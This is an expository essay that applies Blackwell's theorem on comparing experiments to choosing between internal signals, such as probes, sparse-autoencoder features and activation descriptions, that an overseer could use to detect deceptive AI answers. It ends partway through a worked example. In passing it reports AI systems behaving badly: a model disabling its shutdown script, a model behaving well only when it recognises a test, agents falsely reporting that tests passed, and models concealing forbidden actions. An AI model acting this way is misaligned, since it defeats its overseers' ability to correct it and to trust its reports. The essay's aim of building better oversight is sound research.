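# When one learned representation is more useful to an overseer than another

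## Representations as evidence for a decision

The comparison of experiments is the study, within statistical decision theory, of when one source of evidence is more useful than another. Its central result is a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1951 and extended in 1953. The theorem gives the exact condition under which one source of evidence is at least as useful as another to every user, whatever their decision or prior beliefs. It is relevant to AI because researchers can now read many different quantities from inside a neural network, and someone has to choose which to rely on.

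The overseer is the person, program or model that decides what to do about an AI system's behaviour. Suppose a language model has answered a question, and the overseer must either flag the answer for investigation or let it pass. The overseer cannot see directly whether the answer is deceptive, but can read one of two signals taken from the model's internals. Signal 1 reads "high" on 90% of deceptive answers and on 10% of honest ones. Signal 2 is a copy of signal 1 that is flipped 20% of the time, from "high" to "low" or from "low" to "high". The overseer has no reason to choose signal 2, however common deception is and however harmful a missed case would be. For most pairs of signals, though, the better one depends on the decision. Blackwell's theorem separates these two situations.

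### What an overseer can read

A language model splits text into short units called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, the network computes a vector of numbers called an activation. Nobody chose what these numbers should stand for. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that people specify how models learn but not what they learn, in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks. An overseer given only an activation has a long list of unlabelled numbers.

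A probe is a small model that predicts some property from activations. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), another review, presents probing as ordinary supervised learning. Researchers collect activations labeled with known values of the property, train a light classifier to predict those values, and test it on held-out examples. They can attach a probe at any layer without changing the network. Early probes mostly targeted linguistic properties such as syntactic category or sentence length. An overseer would want a probe trained on deceptive and honest answers, and would read its score.

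A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a short list of active features. Researchers hope that each feature will match something a person can recognise. The method builds on decades of work on sparse coding, and by mid-2024 researchers were using it to extract features from models with billions of parameters, according to Barez and colleagues. Their survey also lists problems with the method: features that never activate, duplicate features, features that split, features that absorb others, and features that change when training starts from a different random seed.

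An overseer can also have a language model, sometimes one fine-tuned for the purpose, take an activation as input and describe it in ordinary language.

A representation is any internal quantity, or anything computed from one, that someone offers to the overseer as evidence. Probe scores, SAE features and text descriptions are all computed from activations, which matters a good deal for how the theory ranks them.

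### States, experiments and the value of a signal

The state is the fact that the overseer needs but cannot see. In the running example it has two values, deceptive and honest. An experiment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation in each state. The term comes from statistics; economists tend to write "signal structure" and information theorists "channel". When there are finitely many states and observations, an experiment is a table with one row per state, whose rows each sum to one. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an online lecture with worked code, calls such a table a Markov matrix. Signal 1 has the row (0.9, 0.1) for deceptive answers and the row (0.1, 0.9) for honest ones.

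A decision problem adds the prior probability of each state, a set of actions, and a payoff for each action in each state. An overseer with no signal has to pick the one action that does best on average under the prior. With a signal, the overseer first revises the prior in light of the reading, using Bayes' rule, and then picks the best action for that reading. The value of information is the gain from the second arrangement over the first. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, a set of graduate lecture notes, defines it in effect as

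V = E[ maxₐ E[u(a, θ) | s] ] − maxₐ E[u(a, θ)]

where θ is the state, s the reading, a the action and u the payoff. In the first term the maximum sits inside the outer expectation, because the overseer may choose afresh after every reading. V is never negative, since the overseer can always ignore the signal. It can easily be zero, though, even for a signal that moves beliefs a long way. Say that only 5% of answers are deceptive and the overseer earns one point for each correct call. A "high" on signal 1 raises the probability of deception from 5% to about 32%, which is a large change and still not enough to make flagging the better bet. The overseer lets everything pass with or without the signal, and the signal is worth nothing in that decision.

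A garbling of a signal is a second signal that one can produce by processing the first, possibly with added randomness, without consulting the state. Rounding a score, deleting half the features on a list, and adding noise are all garblings. *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Börgers, 2023) defines experiment Q as a garbling of experiment P when PM = Q for some Markov matrix M, whose rows give the probability of each new reading for each old one. The restriction on consulting the state is essential because a process with access to whether the answer was deceptive could turn pure noise into a perfect signal.

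### Blackwell's theorem

Take two experiments P and Q about the same state. The theorem is that the following statements are equivalent:

1. Q is a garbling of P.
2. Every decision rule that an overseer can achieve with Q is also achievable with P, where a decision rule means the resulting probability of each action in each state.
3. For every prior and every payoff, the best expected payoff with P is at least as high as the best expected payoff with Q.

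When these statements hold, P Blackwell-dominates Q. The first concerns only two tables of probabilities, while the third covers infinitely many decisions, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

Blackwell set out a method for comparing experiments in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), a paper in the proceedings of a Berkeley symposium. According to Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman had introduced the original method, and Sherman and Stein then showed that Blackwell's was equivalent to it for experiments with finitely many outcomes. The 1953 paper gave a new proof and removed the restriction to finitely many outcomes. That extension is useful for activations, which are vectors of real numbers and can take infinitely many values.

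If Q is a garbling of P, then for any decision, an overseer's best expected payoff with P is at least as high as with Q. The overseer can use the reading from P to pick a row of M, then draw a random reading from that row. The drawn reading has the same probabilities in each state as a reading from Q, so applying the best rule for Q to it gives the same expected payoff. Holding P also allows other rules, some of which may do better.

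The converse is harder to prove because it must derive one particular matrix from a claim about all decisions. Liang supposes that no Markov matrix turns P into Q, then constructs a decision in which Q is more useful. The possible actions are the readings of Q, and one rule is to report whatever Q reads. An overseer with Q can follow this rule directly. An overseer with P cannot match its probabilities, because any way of matching them would be a Markov matrix that turns P into Q. The set of rules achievable with P is closed, bounded and convex (two rules can be mixed by tossing a coin between them), so a hyperplane separates it from the rule based on Q. The hyperplane's equation has one coefficient for each pair of action and state. Using these coefficients as payoffs and giving every state the same prior probability produces a decision problem in which Q does strictly better than every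 rule based on P.

Börgers, working from a 1954 textbook by Blackwell and Girshick, reaches the same conclusion with a zero-sum game. One player sets a loss for each reading in each state, trying to make a garbled version of P do worse than Q, and the other player chooses the garbling. At the outset it is clear only that for each table of losses, some garbling of P does no worse than Q, and different tables might need different garblings. But the game has an equilibrium, and the equilibrium garbling does no worse than Q for every table. This garbled P must be exactly Q. If it differed anywhere, it would give some reading more probability than Q does in some state, and the first player could win by placing a loss on that reading in that state alone.

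To establish the third statement for every prior, it is enough to check one prior that gives each state a nonzero probability. If P does at least as well as Q for every payoff under that prior, it does so under all priors, because rescaling the payoffs state by state has the same effect as changing the prior. An overseer can therefore know that one signal dominates another without knowing how often a model deceives.

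### The two signals in numbers

The matrix that turns signal 1 into signal 2 is the description of the flips:

| | Signal 2 reads "high" | Signal 2 reads "low" |
|---|---|---|
| Signal 1 reads "high" | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Signal 1 reads "low" | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Signal 2 therefore reads "high" with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 on a deceptive answer and 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26 on an honest one. Suppose half of all answers are deceptive, and the payoff is one for a correct call and zero for a wrong one. Without a signal, the overseer's best expected payoff is 0.50. Flagging on "high" raises it to 0.90 with signal 1 and 0.74 with signal 2. The values of information are therefore 0.40 and 0.24, which agrees with the general formula in Liang, q − 1/2, for a symmetric signal that is right with probability q.

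No garbling can turn signal 2 back into signal 1, because the only matrix that would do so has entries of 4/3 and −1/3, which are not probabilities. Later processing therefore cannot restore the information lost to the random flips.

The same relation holds between the overseer's beliefs. After signal 1 the probability of deception is either 0.9 or 0.1, and after signal 2 it is either 0.74 or 0.26. Each belief after signal 2 is a weighted average of the two beliefs after signal 1. For example, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. In general, the better experiment spreads beliefs farther from the prior without changing their average, a result QuantEcon attributes to the economist Richard Kihlstrom.

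Dominance guarantees only that one representation is at least as useful as another. One of Liang's exercises concerns a signal that is right three times in four. Two independent readings dominate one, since the overseer can ignore the second. But with equal priors and accuracy as the payoff, the second reading adds nothing. If the readings agree, the overseer makes the choice the first one alone would have suggested, and if they disagree, both answers are equally likely. The second reading can help when one kind of error is worse than the other.

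The theorem compares having P alone with having Q alone, so it does not establish whether Q would help an overseer who already has P. Signal 2 adds nothing to signal 1 only because the flips in this example are pure noise. Signal 1 would still dominate a different signal with the same 0.74 and 0.26 but with errors unrelated to signal 1's, yet that signal could help an overseer who read both.

### Signals that the order does not rank

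Blackwell dominance is a partial order, and many pairs are incomparable, meaning that neither member dominates the other. For example, suppose a third signal, signal 3, never reads "high" on an honest answer but reads "high" on only half of the deceptive ones. Signal 3 cannot be a garbling of signal 1, because signal 1 gives both readings in both states, so any processing of it that ever produced a "high" would sometimes do so on honest answers. Signal 1 cannot be a garbling of signal 3 either, because signal 3 misses too many deceptive answers for any processing of it to produce "high" on 90% of them and on only 10% of honest ones. The best achievable payoffs in four decision problems are as follows.

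| Decision problem | No signal | Signal 1 | Signal 2 | Signal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half deceptive; 1 point per correct call | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 5% deceptive; 1 point per correct call | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.975 |
| 5% deceptive; a miss costs 10, a false flag 1 | −0.50 | −0.145 | −0.377 | −0.25 |
| Half deceptive; a miss costs 2.5, a false flag 1 | −0.50 | −0.175 | −0.455 | −0.50 |

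Signal 1 is always at least as useful as signal 2, as the theorem requires. Changing only the base rate of deception can reverse the order of signals 1 and 3. Signal 1 is much more useful when half the answers are deceptive, but worthless compared with signal 3 when 5% are. Signal 3 beats signal 2 in the first three problems but loses in the fourth, so testing only the first three could wrongly suggest that signal 3 is better in general. Wins on particular tasks are evidence about those tasks, and no finite number of them establishes dominance.

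Scoring each signal with a single number, such as the variance of the beliefs it produces or the reduction in entropy (Shannon's measure of uncertainty), ranks every pair of signals. Such a score cannot be equivalent to Blackwell's order, as Liang notes of variance, because it arbitrarily ranks pairs that Blackwell's order leaves unranked. Economists have also looked for orders that are looser than Blackwell's but still based on decisions. *Weighted Garbling* (2024), which describes Blackwell's order as "quite demanding", relaxes the definition of garbling and relates the new order to the worst-case ratio between the values of two experiments.

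### The overseer that the theorem assumes

The overseer in the theorem knows the probabilities in both tables, updates by Bayes' rule, and can compute any function of a reading without effort. Real overseers fall short in all three respects, and this can reverse the ranking. An overseer who had the labels on both signals backwards would be right 10% of the time with signal 1 and 26% of the time with signal 2. Signal 2, the dominated signal, would then be more useful than signal 1, and having no signal would be better than having either.

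More information can lead to worse decisions when people depart from Bayes' rule. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) considers people who reach the Bayesian belief and then distort it in some fixed way, for instance by always overreacting. Within that class, Bayes' rule is the only updating rule under which more information never hurts in any decision and helps in some. With three or more states, the only continuous rules under which more information never hurts are Bayes' rule and holding one belief regardless of the evidence.

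Free computation is the least realistic assumption for AI oversight. A probe score is a function of an activation, so it is a garbling of that activation, as is a list of SAE features or a text description produced from the activation alone. The theorem implies that an ideal overseer would always do at least as well with the raw activation. People build probes and descriptions anyway because they cannot work out what thousands of unlabelled numbers imply about deception. The order ranks evidence by what a perfect user could do with it, so an actual user may reasonably prefer the garbled version.

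### How the idea reached AI

Machine learning researchers first used the comparison of experiments to study feature learning. Van Rooyen and Williamson's *Le Cam meets LeCun* (2014) applied it to when features learned from unlabelled data can serve any later task. Van Rooyen's *On Experiments* (2025) restates the theory with shorter proofs.

The Blackwell order entered AI alignment through a question about knowledge. Alex Flint, an independent researcher, wrote a series of posts on what it means for a system to accumulate knowledge, including *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021). In another post, on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research, Flint examined the Blackwell order as a possible formal definition. Flint wanted to establish what an AI system knows without having to trust its answers. For example, if a robot vacuum cleaner had built up a sophisticated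 understanding of human psychology, its owners might want to shut it down. They would have much less to worry about if it had only recorded data from which somebody could in principle derive one.

The Blackwell order does not capture that distinction, and if anything reverses it. Whatever the robot works out from its recordings is a garbling of them, so the recordings rank at least as high as the understanding. Flint recognised that computation never adds information, yet agents with limited memory must compute to select what to keep. He concluded that the formalism helped only a little with the original question.

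Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, makes a stronger claim based on Flint's post, that an AI whose model of the world is a garbling of reality will make suboptimal decisions for any objective. This is an overstatement because every signal is a garbling of one that reveals the state outright, so the description fits all imperfect representations, and even a heavily garbled one can be perfect for a particular purpose. A signal that revealed only whether an answer was deceptive would be all the flagging overseer needed. Paxton more plausibly lists a practical test for dominance between language models' representations as an open problem. Direct applications of the order to overseeing such models are still rare.

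A commenter on Flint's post raised the more basic objection that the framework allows every possible payoff, so any piece of information is useful under some payoff. For example, a probe that detected whether an answer contained an even number of commas would be valuable to someone paid to guess that. Usefulness therefore cannot separate relevant from irrelevant information in the ordinary sense of those words. The commenter added that one could restrict the payoffs or limit computation, but that anyone starting from Shannon's information theory could do the same.

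This objection seems right about the Blackwell order as a definition of knowledge. It is much weaker against the order as a tool for an overseer, who has a short list of possible actions and at least a rough idea of how bad each kind of mistake would be. The overseer can narrow the payoffs by writing down the decision that the signal is supposed to inform.

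## Choosing the property to detect and the decision it serves

Before comparing two representations, the overseer has to write down the state to detect, a way of establishing its true value, the available actions, the payoffs, the base rate and the population of cases.

Suppose a company uses a language model as a coding agent that runs commands and then reports on its work. The overseer wants to catch reports claiming that a test passed when the agent never ran it. The state is whether a report contains such a claim. The ground truth is the correct value of the state in the cases used for the comparison, and it comes from the log of commands. The overseer can accept a report or hold it for a human reviewer. Holding an honest report might take the reviewer ten minutes, while accepting a false one might let a bug reach customers. The base rate is the share of reports that contain a false claim.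 The population might be last month's internal work rather than a set of prompts written to provoke lying.

Dominance lets an overseer compare representations without specifying the payoffs or the base rate, but the overseer still has to specify the population, because the probabilities in an experiment's table are frequencies in some collection of cases. For example, in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026), monitors that read text descriptions of activations could usually pick out the right account of a conversation when the alternatives came from other conversations, but barely managed it when the alternatives were copies of the true account with one or two details changed.

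### Three meanings of "deceptive"

"Deceptive" has served as the state so far, but the word covers at least three different states. A statement can be false, the model can represent a statement as false while making it, or the model can intend to mislead. Imagine 100 answers that divide as follows:

- 70 are true and sincere.
- 15 are honest mistakes, which the model represents as true.
- 8 are false statements in stories that users asked for, which the model represents as false.
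- 5 are lies, which the model also represents as false.
- 2 are true statements that the model chose in order to mislead.

Now take two idealised detectors. A fact-checker flags every false statement, and a belief probe flags every statement that the model represents as false.

| Property to detect | Cases | Fact-checker: caught / wrongly flagged | Belief probe: caught / wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
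| The statement is false | 28 | 28 / 0 | 13 / 0 |
| The model represents it as false | 13 | 13 / 15 | 13 / 0 |
| The model intends to mislead | 7 | 5 / 23 | 5 / 8 |

The fact-checker dominates the belief probe for detecting false statements, and the belief probe dominates for the other two properties. Even a perfect belief probe is a mediocre detector of intent, because eight of its 13 flags are for fiction that users requested and it misses both misleading truths. Which property matters depends partly on what the overseer can do. An overseer who can only correct answers before users see them should look for falsehood, while one deciding whether to retrain the model probably cares more about intent.

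Real behaviour can be hard to place in such a scheme. *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic's interpretability team, describes an experiment on the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions the researchers gave it. When they added a statement that the user intended harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1%. The wrong answers were plainly false, but the researchers still had to ask whether the model took them to be true and whether it was strategically withholding the right ones.

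They traced the errors to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. Features that detect harm interacted with a refusal feature and reduced attention to the correct choice. Suppressing the refusal feature alone restored accuracy to 93%. Accuracy alone can't show whether the model answered wrongly on purpose, since a model that guessed throughout would score about 50%, and so would one that deliberately gave the wrong answer half the time. An overseer who labelled all these answers "deceptive" and trained a probe on them might get a probe that detects refusal.

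### When activations can add to a transcript

Once the state is on paper, the overseer can ask whether the model's internals could help at all. Let Y be the state, T the transcript, θ the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and H its activations while it processes T. The network computes its activations from its weights and the text, so

H = f(θ, T), and therefore P(Y | T, θ, H) = P(Y | T, θ).

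An ideal overseer with the transcript and the weights could compute H unaided, so seeing H would not change its beliefs or its best action and would have no value. This holds for any Y, including a hidden intention. Denamganaï reaches the same conclusion using mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Someone who knows the weights can compute the full set of activations from the transcript. They can also recover the transcript from the activations, because the first layer encodes each token, so the two are equally informative.

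The conclusion changes when the overseer is uncertain about the weights. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody fine-tuned the model (trained it further) to pursue a hidden goal. On a given input, the fine-tuned and original models would write the same text, so the transcript leaves the probability at 10%. If a reading of the model's activations is high in 80% of cases for the fine-tuned model and 5% for the original, a high reading raises the probability to 64%. Activations depend on the weights, so they can provide evidence about a model's training that the transcript lacks.

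Developers have the model's weights, so they are not uncertain in this sense. Reading activations must therefore be useful to them mostly because computation is limited, which is also why probes and text descriptions are worth building.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports audits in which AI agents used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to investigate a model that its developers had deliberately misaligned. An NLA is a pair of models, one that describes an activation in text and one that rebuilds the activation from that text. Agents with NLAs outperformed baselines and could succeed even without access to the model's training data, which resembles the position of an overseer who is uncertain about training. But the agents also had limited computation, so the result does not show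 how much of the NLAs' usefulness depended on each limitation.

Most tools read only part of H. A single activation does not determine what the model does next, because later layers also draw on earlier positions. It also may not retain every detail of the input. Access to more activations raises the limit on what an overseer could learn, but a particular reader may not extract any more information.

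### Facts about the text and facts about the processing

A transcript-level fact is one that the text of the conversation determines, such as whether the user asks about trademark compliance. For facts that the conversation up to the activation determines, Denamganaï proves that

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; T) = H(Y),

where h is one activation, Z is a text description of it, and I is mutual information. H(Y) here is the entropy of the state, which is all there is to know about it. The proof assumes that the weights are independent of the conversation. A competent reader of the transcript therefore sets the ceiling for such facts, and a monitor that reads activations can at best reach it more cheaply. The coding agent's false claim about a test is a fact of this kind if the transcript includes the command log.

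Processing-level facts concern what the model computes, plans or intends. The transcript may not reveal them. For example, it may not show whether the agent knew that its claim was false. A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, sometimes mentions these facts. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, worries that this will happen less often, and reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

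No log records a processing-level fact, so researchers need another way to establish the ground truth, such as a counterfactual run, in which they change one part of the input and run the model again. Denamganaï did this to label whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. The hint made the difference if the model gives the hinted answer with the hint and a different one without it, but not if the answer stays the same. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a careful comparison needs either repeated runs or a procedure that removes the randomness.

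Counterfactual runs can also test explanations of apparent misbehaviour. In the post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to resist being shut down. The model was solving maths problems in a terminal, and its instructions said that it would be shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. After reading the chain of thought, the team suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused the model. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

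This is good evidence that the conflict between instructions caused the behaviour, but weaker evidence about intent. A model that preferred to keep running but obeyed clear orders would have responded to the new prompt in the same way. The overseer can establish by experiment what a behaviour depends on, but would also have to interpret the results to call the cause "confusion" or "a wish to survive".

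Researchers can also create the property they want to detect. Nanda and colleagues describe an exercise in which one group fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal and another group, who had not been told the goal, tried to discover it. Inserting the goal makes the ground truth certain, but an inserted goal may leave different traces from one that arises in ordinary training.

Counterfactual runs, which repeat a case with part of the prompt removed, are more practical as a source of labels for a cheaper signal than as a replacement for a detector. An overseer who could rerun every case might not need a detector. For example, whether a hint caused an answer follows from the weights and the transcript, so an ideal overseer would already know it. In practice, the overseer does not know which part of a long prompt to remove, and rerunning every conversation costs money.

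A plausible interpretation of a model's internals can also correspond to nothing the model has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found regions of its brain that predicted social emotions. Probes, sparse autoencoders and other methods can similarly produce convincing explanations of neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each finding against an explicit alternative hypothesis. An overseer would therefore name another process that could produce the same readings and include cases of it in the comparison.

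### The trap in merging states

Overseers often merge states to keep a comparison manageable, for instance by sorting every answer into "deliberate falsehood" or "anything else". Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, show that a ranking of signals based on merged states can fail when those states are separated again. One can read their abstract example as a choice between two signals about a model's answers. The overseer can either repair an answer or investigate the model. The overseer earns one point for repairing an honest mistake or investigating a deliberate falsehood, and nothing otherwise.

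| State | Probability of the state | Coarse signal reads "high" | Fine signal reads "high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 3/8 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Honest mistake | 3/8 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Deliberate falsehood | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |

Only the fine signal can distinguish correct answers from honest mistakes, and only partly. If the overseer treats those two states as one, the signals are equally useful, because both are "high" for every deliberate falsehood and for one third of all other answers.

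With the states kept apart, the coarse signal is more useful for this decision. Each signal reads "high" half the time. When the coarse signal reads "low", half of the answers are honest mistakes, so repairing earns 1/2 on average. When it reads "high", half are deliberate falsehoods, so investigating also earns 1/2, and the expected payoff is 1/2. When the fine signal reads "low", only a quarter of the answers are honest mistakes, so repairing earns 1/4. When it reads "high", honest mistakes and deliberate falsehoods are equally likely, and either action earns 1/2. The expected payoff is 3/8. An overseer with no signal could also earn 3/8 by repairing every answer, so the fine signal adds nothing to the expected payoff here.

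But the fine signal has about 0.66 bits of mutual information with the state, while the coarse signal has 0.31. Much of the difference comes from identifying correct answers, for which both actions have zero utility. An overseer who wanted to know which answers were correct would do better with the fine signal, so neither signal dominates when the three states are kept separate.

The merged comparison can be even more misleading than a tie. If we flip the coarse signal at random 5% of the time, the fine signal strictly dominates it on the merged states. But the flipped signal still earns about 0.48 in the original decision, well above 3/8.

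Merging honest mistakes with correct answers becomes a problem when the evidence is imperfect and the overseer must trade one error against another. Repairing beats investigating by one point for an honest mistake, but the two score the same for a correct answer, and the overseer cannot see that difference in the merged state. If the overseer knew for certain whether a falsehood was deliberate, it could always choose the best action in this example without separating the two states. For a given decision and a fixed mix of cases, merging is safe if the payoff gap between any two actions is the same in every state being merged.

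Dominance never depends on the base rates of the states, but it can depend on the mix of cases inside a merged state, even when the signals themselves don't change. If honest mistakes made up only 10% of the answers that were not deliberate falsehoods, the fine signal would wrongly read "high" on about 7% of that group, compared with 33% for the coarse signal, and the fine signal would dominate. If honest mistakes made up 90%, the fine signal would wrongly read "high" on 60% of the group, and the coarse signal would dominate.

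If one signal dominates another on the separate states, it also dominates after the overseer merges them, provided the states are mixed in the same proportions for both signals. It is therefore safer to start with separate states and merge them later. However, the overseer then needs labelled cases of every state, and dominance becomes harder to find as the number of states grows.

### A full account or a concrete target

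An overseer can write a specification only for a property that somebody has thought of. This limit is one of the main arguments for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, quotes an early version of this argument by Elhage and colleagues. They observed that people keep discovering unexpected capabilities in large models years after training them, and hoped that reverse-engineering might let researchers anticipate problems in models that do not exist yet. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar argument about jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Developers now find jailbreaks by trial and error, and he argues that they might be able to block all of them systematically if they could look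 inside the model.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes the ambitious version of the goal as reading a network like a computer program, with a description that holds in every context. They say this is difficult because one neuron can contribute to several features, and its contribution varies with context. Even with a perfect list of features, the connections between them would overlap, and strong connections could join features that never interact in practice.

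Nanda and colleagues used to pursue that goal and now recommend concrete targets. They rely on proxy tasks, which can be measured on today's models and track the problem researchers ultimately care about. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged progress largely by how accurately a short list of features could reconstruct an activation. In hindsight, they did not know what a lower but still nonzero error meant. The comparison of experiments suggests that this is because a reconstruction with a small average error can still lose the one distinction a particular decision depends on.

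The team predicted that a classifier built on SAE features would hold up better on unfamiliar data. When they tried it, this was mostly false. They still consider SAEs useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but when the target is already clear, they recommend building a dataset for it.

Lindsey's team provides an example of a concrete target, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When the team subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better at this than the simpler method.

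Anthropic's team has since moved in a similar direction. Lindsey writes that it once focused mainly on fully understanding how models work, and that it now favours research likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He cites the decline in readable reasoning and recent incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to conceal forbidden actions. Investigators of such incidents often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. The team still does some basic research on model cognition.

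Defenders of fuller understanding object that this way of choosing research will miss the most important discoveries. One commenter on the DeepMind team's post asks how Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories before inventing them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the contest is unfair because interpretability methods have extra overhead but must compete on performance with methods that never look inside the model. It argues that research then survives by winning that contest, whether or not it produces any understanding. Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected science may have rarer but larger successes, and they want some of the field to pursue it. They think it already attracts more than its share of researchers because many of them enjoy it most.

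Some researchers also think that a full account is closer than it seemed. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, Nick Cammarata of the AI start-up Goodfire re-examined an early image-recognition network. One neuron had seemed muddled because it responded to both cars and cats, but Cammarata argues that it was detecting a V shape common to both. Goodfire has also studied language models. In one result, summarised by testingthewaters, removing the weakest 92% of certain neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. But Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's post little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

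Blackwell's theorem gives each side limited support. A complete account that people could read would serve every decision, including unforeseen ones. But the theorem does not guarantee this for a partial account, so an overseer has to test it on the decision at hand, like any other signal. This favours concrete targets for anyone who must decide what to flag this year. It does not settle how much research should go towards a fuller account, because that research would be useful largely for problems nobody can yet specify.

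Even a concrete target can merge different states. Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector could do very well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now", and still fail on strategic deception. That detector would score well on a benchmark that labels both as "lie" and contains mostly explicit admissions.

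## Checking whether one representation is a degraded copy of another

Once the states and the population are fixed, the overseer can check whether one signal is a garbling of another. Sometimes the overseer can tell from how the signals are produced, without any labelled cases. Otherwise, the overseer has to estimate a table of probabilities for each signal and search for a matrix that turns one table into the other.

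### Orderings that need no data

Any signal that depends only on an activation and added randomness is a garbling of that activation. This includes probe scores, SAE features and text descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain, for example, that the describing half of an NLA receives one activation inside a fixed prompt and samples its words at random. Denamganaï compares NLAs with Activation Oracles and the logit lens, which also work from activations alone. An Activation Oracle is a lightly fine-tuned copy of the monitored model that answers questions about activations, and the logit lens converts an activation into the tokens it points towards.

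The rule has two conditions. First, the activation must be the reader's only input that bears on the state. If the reader also receives the transcript, its output is a garbling of the activation and the transcript together, and may be more useful than the activation alone. Second, the reader must be the same in every state. Suppose the state is whether somebody secretly fine-tuned the model, and the overseer trains a new reader on whichever model it is given. The reader would then differ between the two states, and its descriptions could contain evidence of the fine-tuning that the activation lacks. NLAs and Activation Oracles both start as copies of the model they read, so this possibility matters when an overseer uses them to investigate a model's training.

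Two representations can both be garblings of the same activation without either being a garbling of the other. A probe score is a garbling of a list of SAE features if it is computed from those features, but not necessarily if it is computed directly from the activation.

A language model computes each layer from the one before, so the activations at all positions of layer 20 are a garbling of the activations at all positions of layer 10. This need not hold for a single position. Suppose the user's first sentence reveals that the conversation is a test. At layer 10, the activation for the last word might have no trace of that sentence, while by layer 20 attention has copied the information across. If the layer-20 activation has also lost a detail about the last word that was present at layer 10, neither activation is a garbling of the other.

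This example requires the traces to vanish completely, and in exact arithmetic they almost never do. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that under mild conditions two different prompts produce different final activations at the last position, with probability one over the random initial weights. Training by gradient descent preserves this property. The paper also compares about five billion pairs of prompts and finds none that share a last-position activation at any layer. An ideal reader who knew the weights could therefore infer a fact that the prompt determines as well from the last-position activation at any layer as from the whole prompt.

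These ties are of little practical use. The two closest activations they found in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B were only 0.001 apart, compared with 0.62 in the last layer, so a small amount of noise could make them indistinguishable. Their algorithm recovers prompts exactly but needs the activation at every position, and they leave efficient recovery from the last activation alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also says that there is only one correct answer and that the difficulty is in computing it. Blackwell's order assumes unlimited computation, so it will rarely separate two layers even when they differ greatly in how easily a probe can use them.

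### A test for finite tables

For many pairs of signals, such as a probe on one layer and a text description of another, the way they were built doesn't show whether one is a degraded copy of the other. If each signal has finitely many readings, the overseer can estimate the tables P and Q from labelled cases and look for a Markov matrix M with PM = Q. The conditions on M are linear in its entries, so linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, will either find such a matrix or show that none exists. In the running example, it would recover the matrix of 20% flips that turns signal 1 into signal 2.

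Continuous scores have to be binned first. The binned score is a garbling of the original, so if the binned version of P dominates Q, P does too. Binning Q is riskier, because the bins might remove the detail that makes Q useful. *Bayesian Prediction under Moment Conditioning* (2025) bounds the loss from binning by how much the probabilities vary within each bin.

A more serious problem is that PM = Q is an exact equation, but the overseer has only estimates. Suppose detector P reads "high" at the rates below, and detector Q is a copy of P with 20% of its readings flipped. The overseer's measurement of one of Q's rates is off by one percentage point.

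| State | P reads "high" | Q reads "high" (true rate) | Q reads "high" (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Honest mistake | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Deliberate falsehood | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

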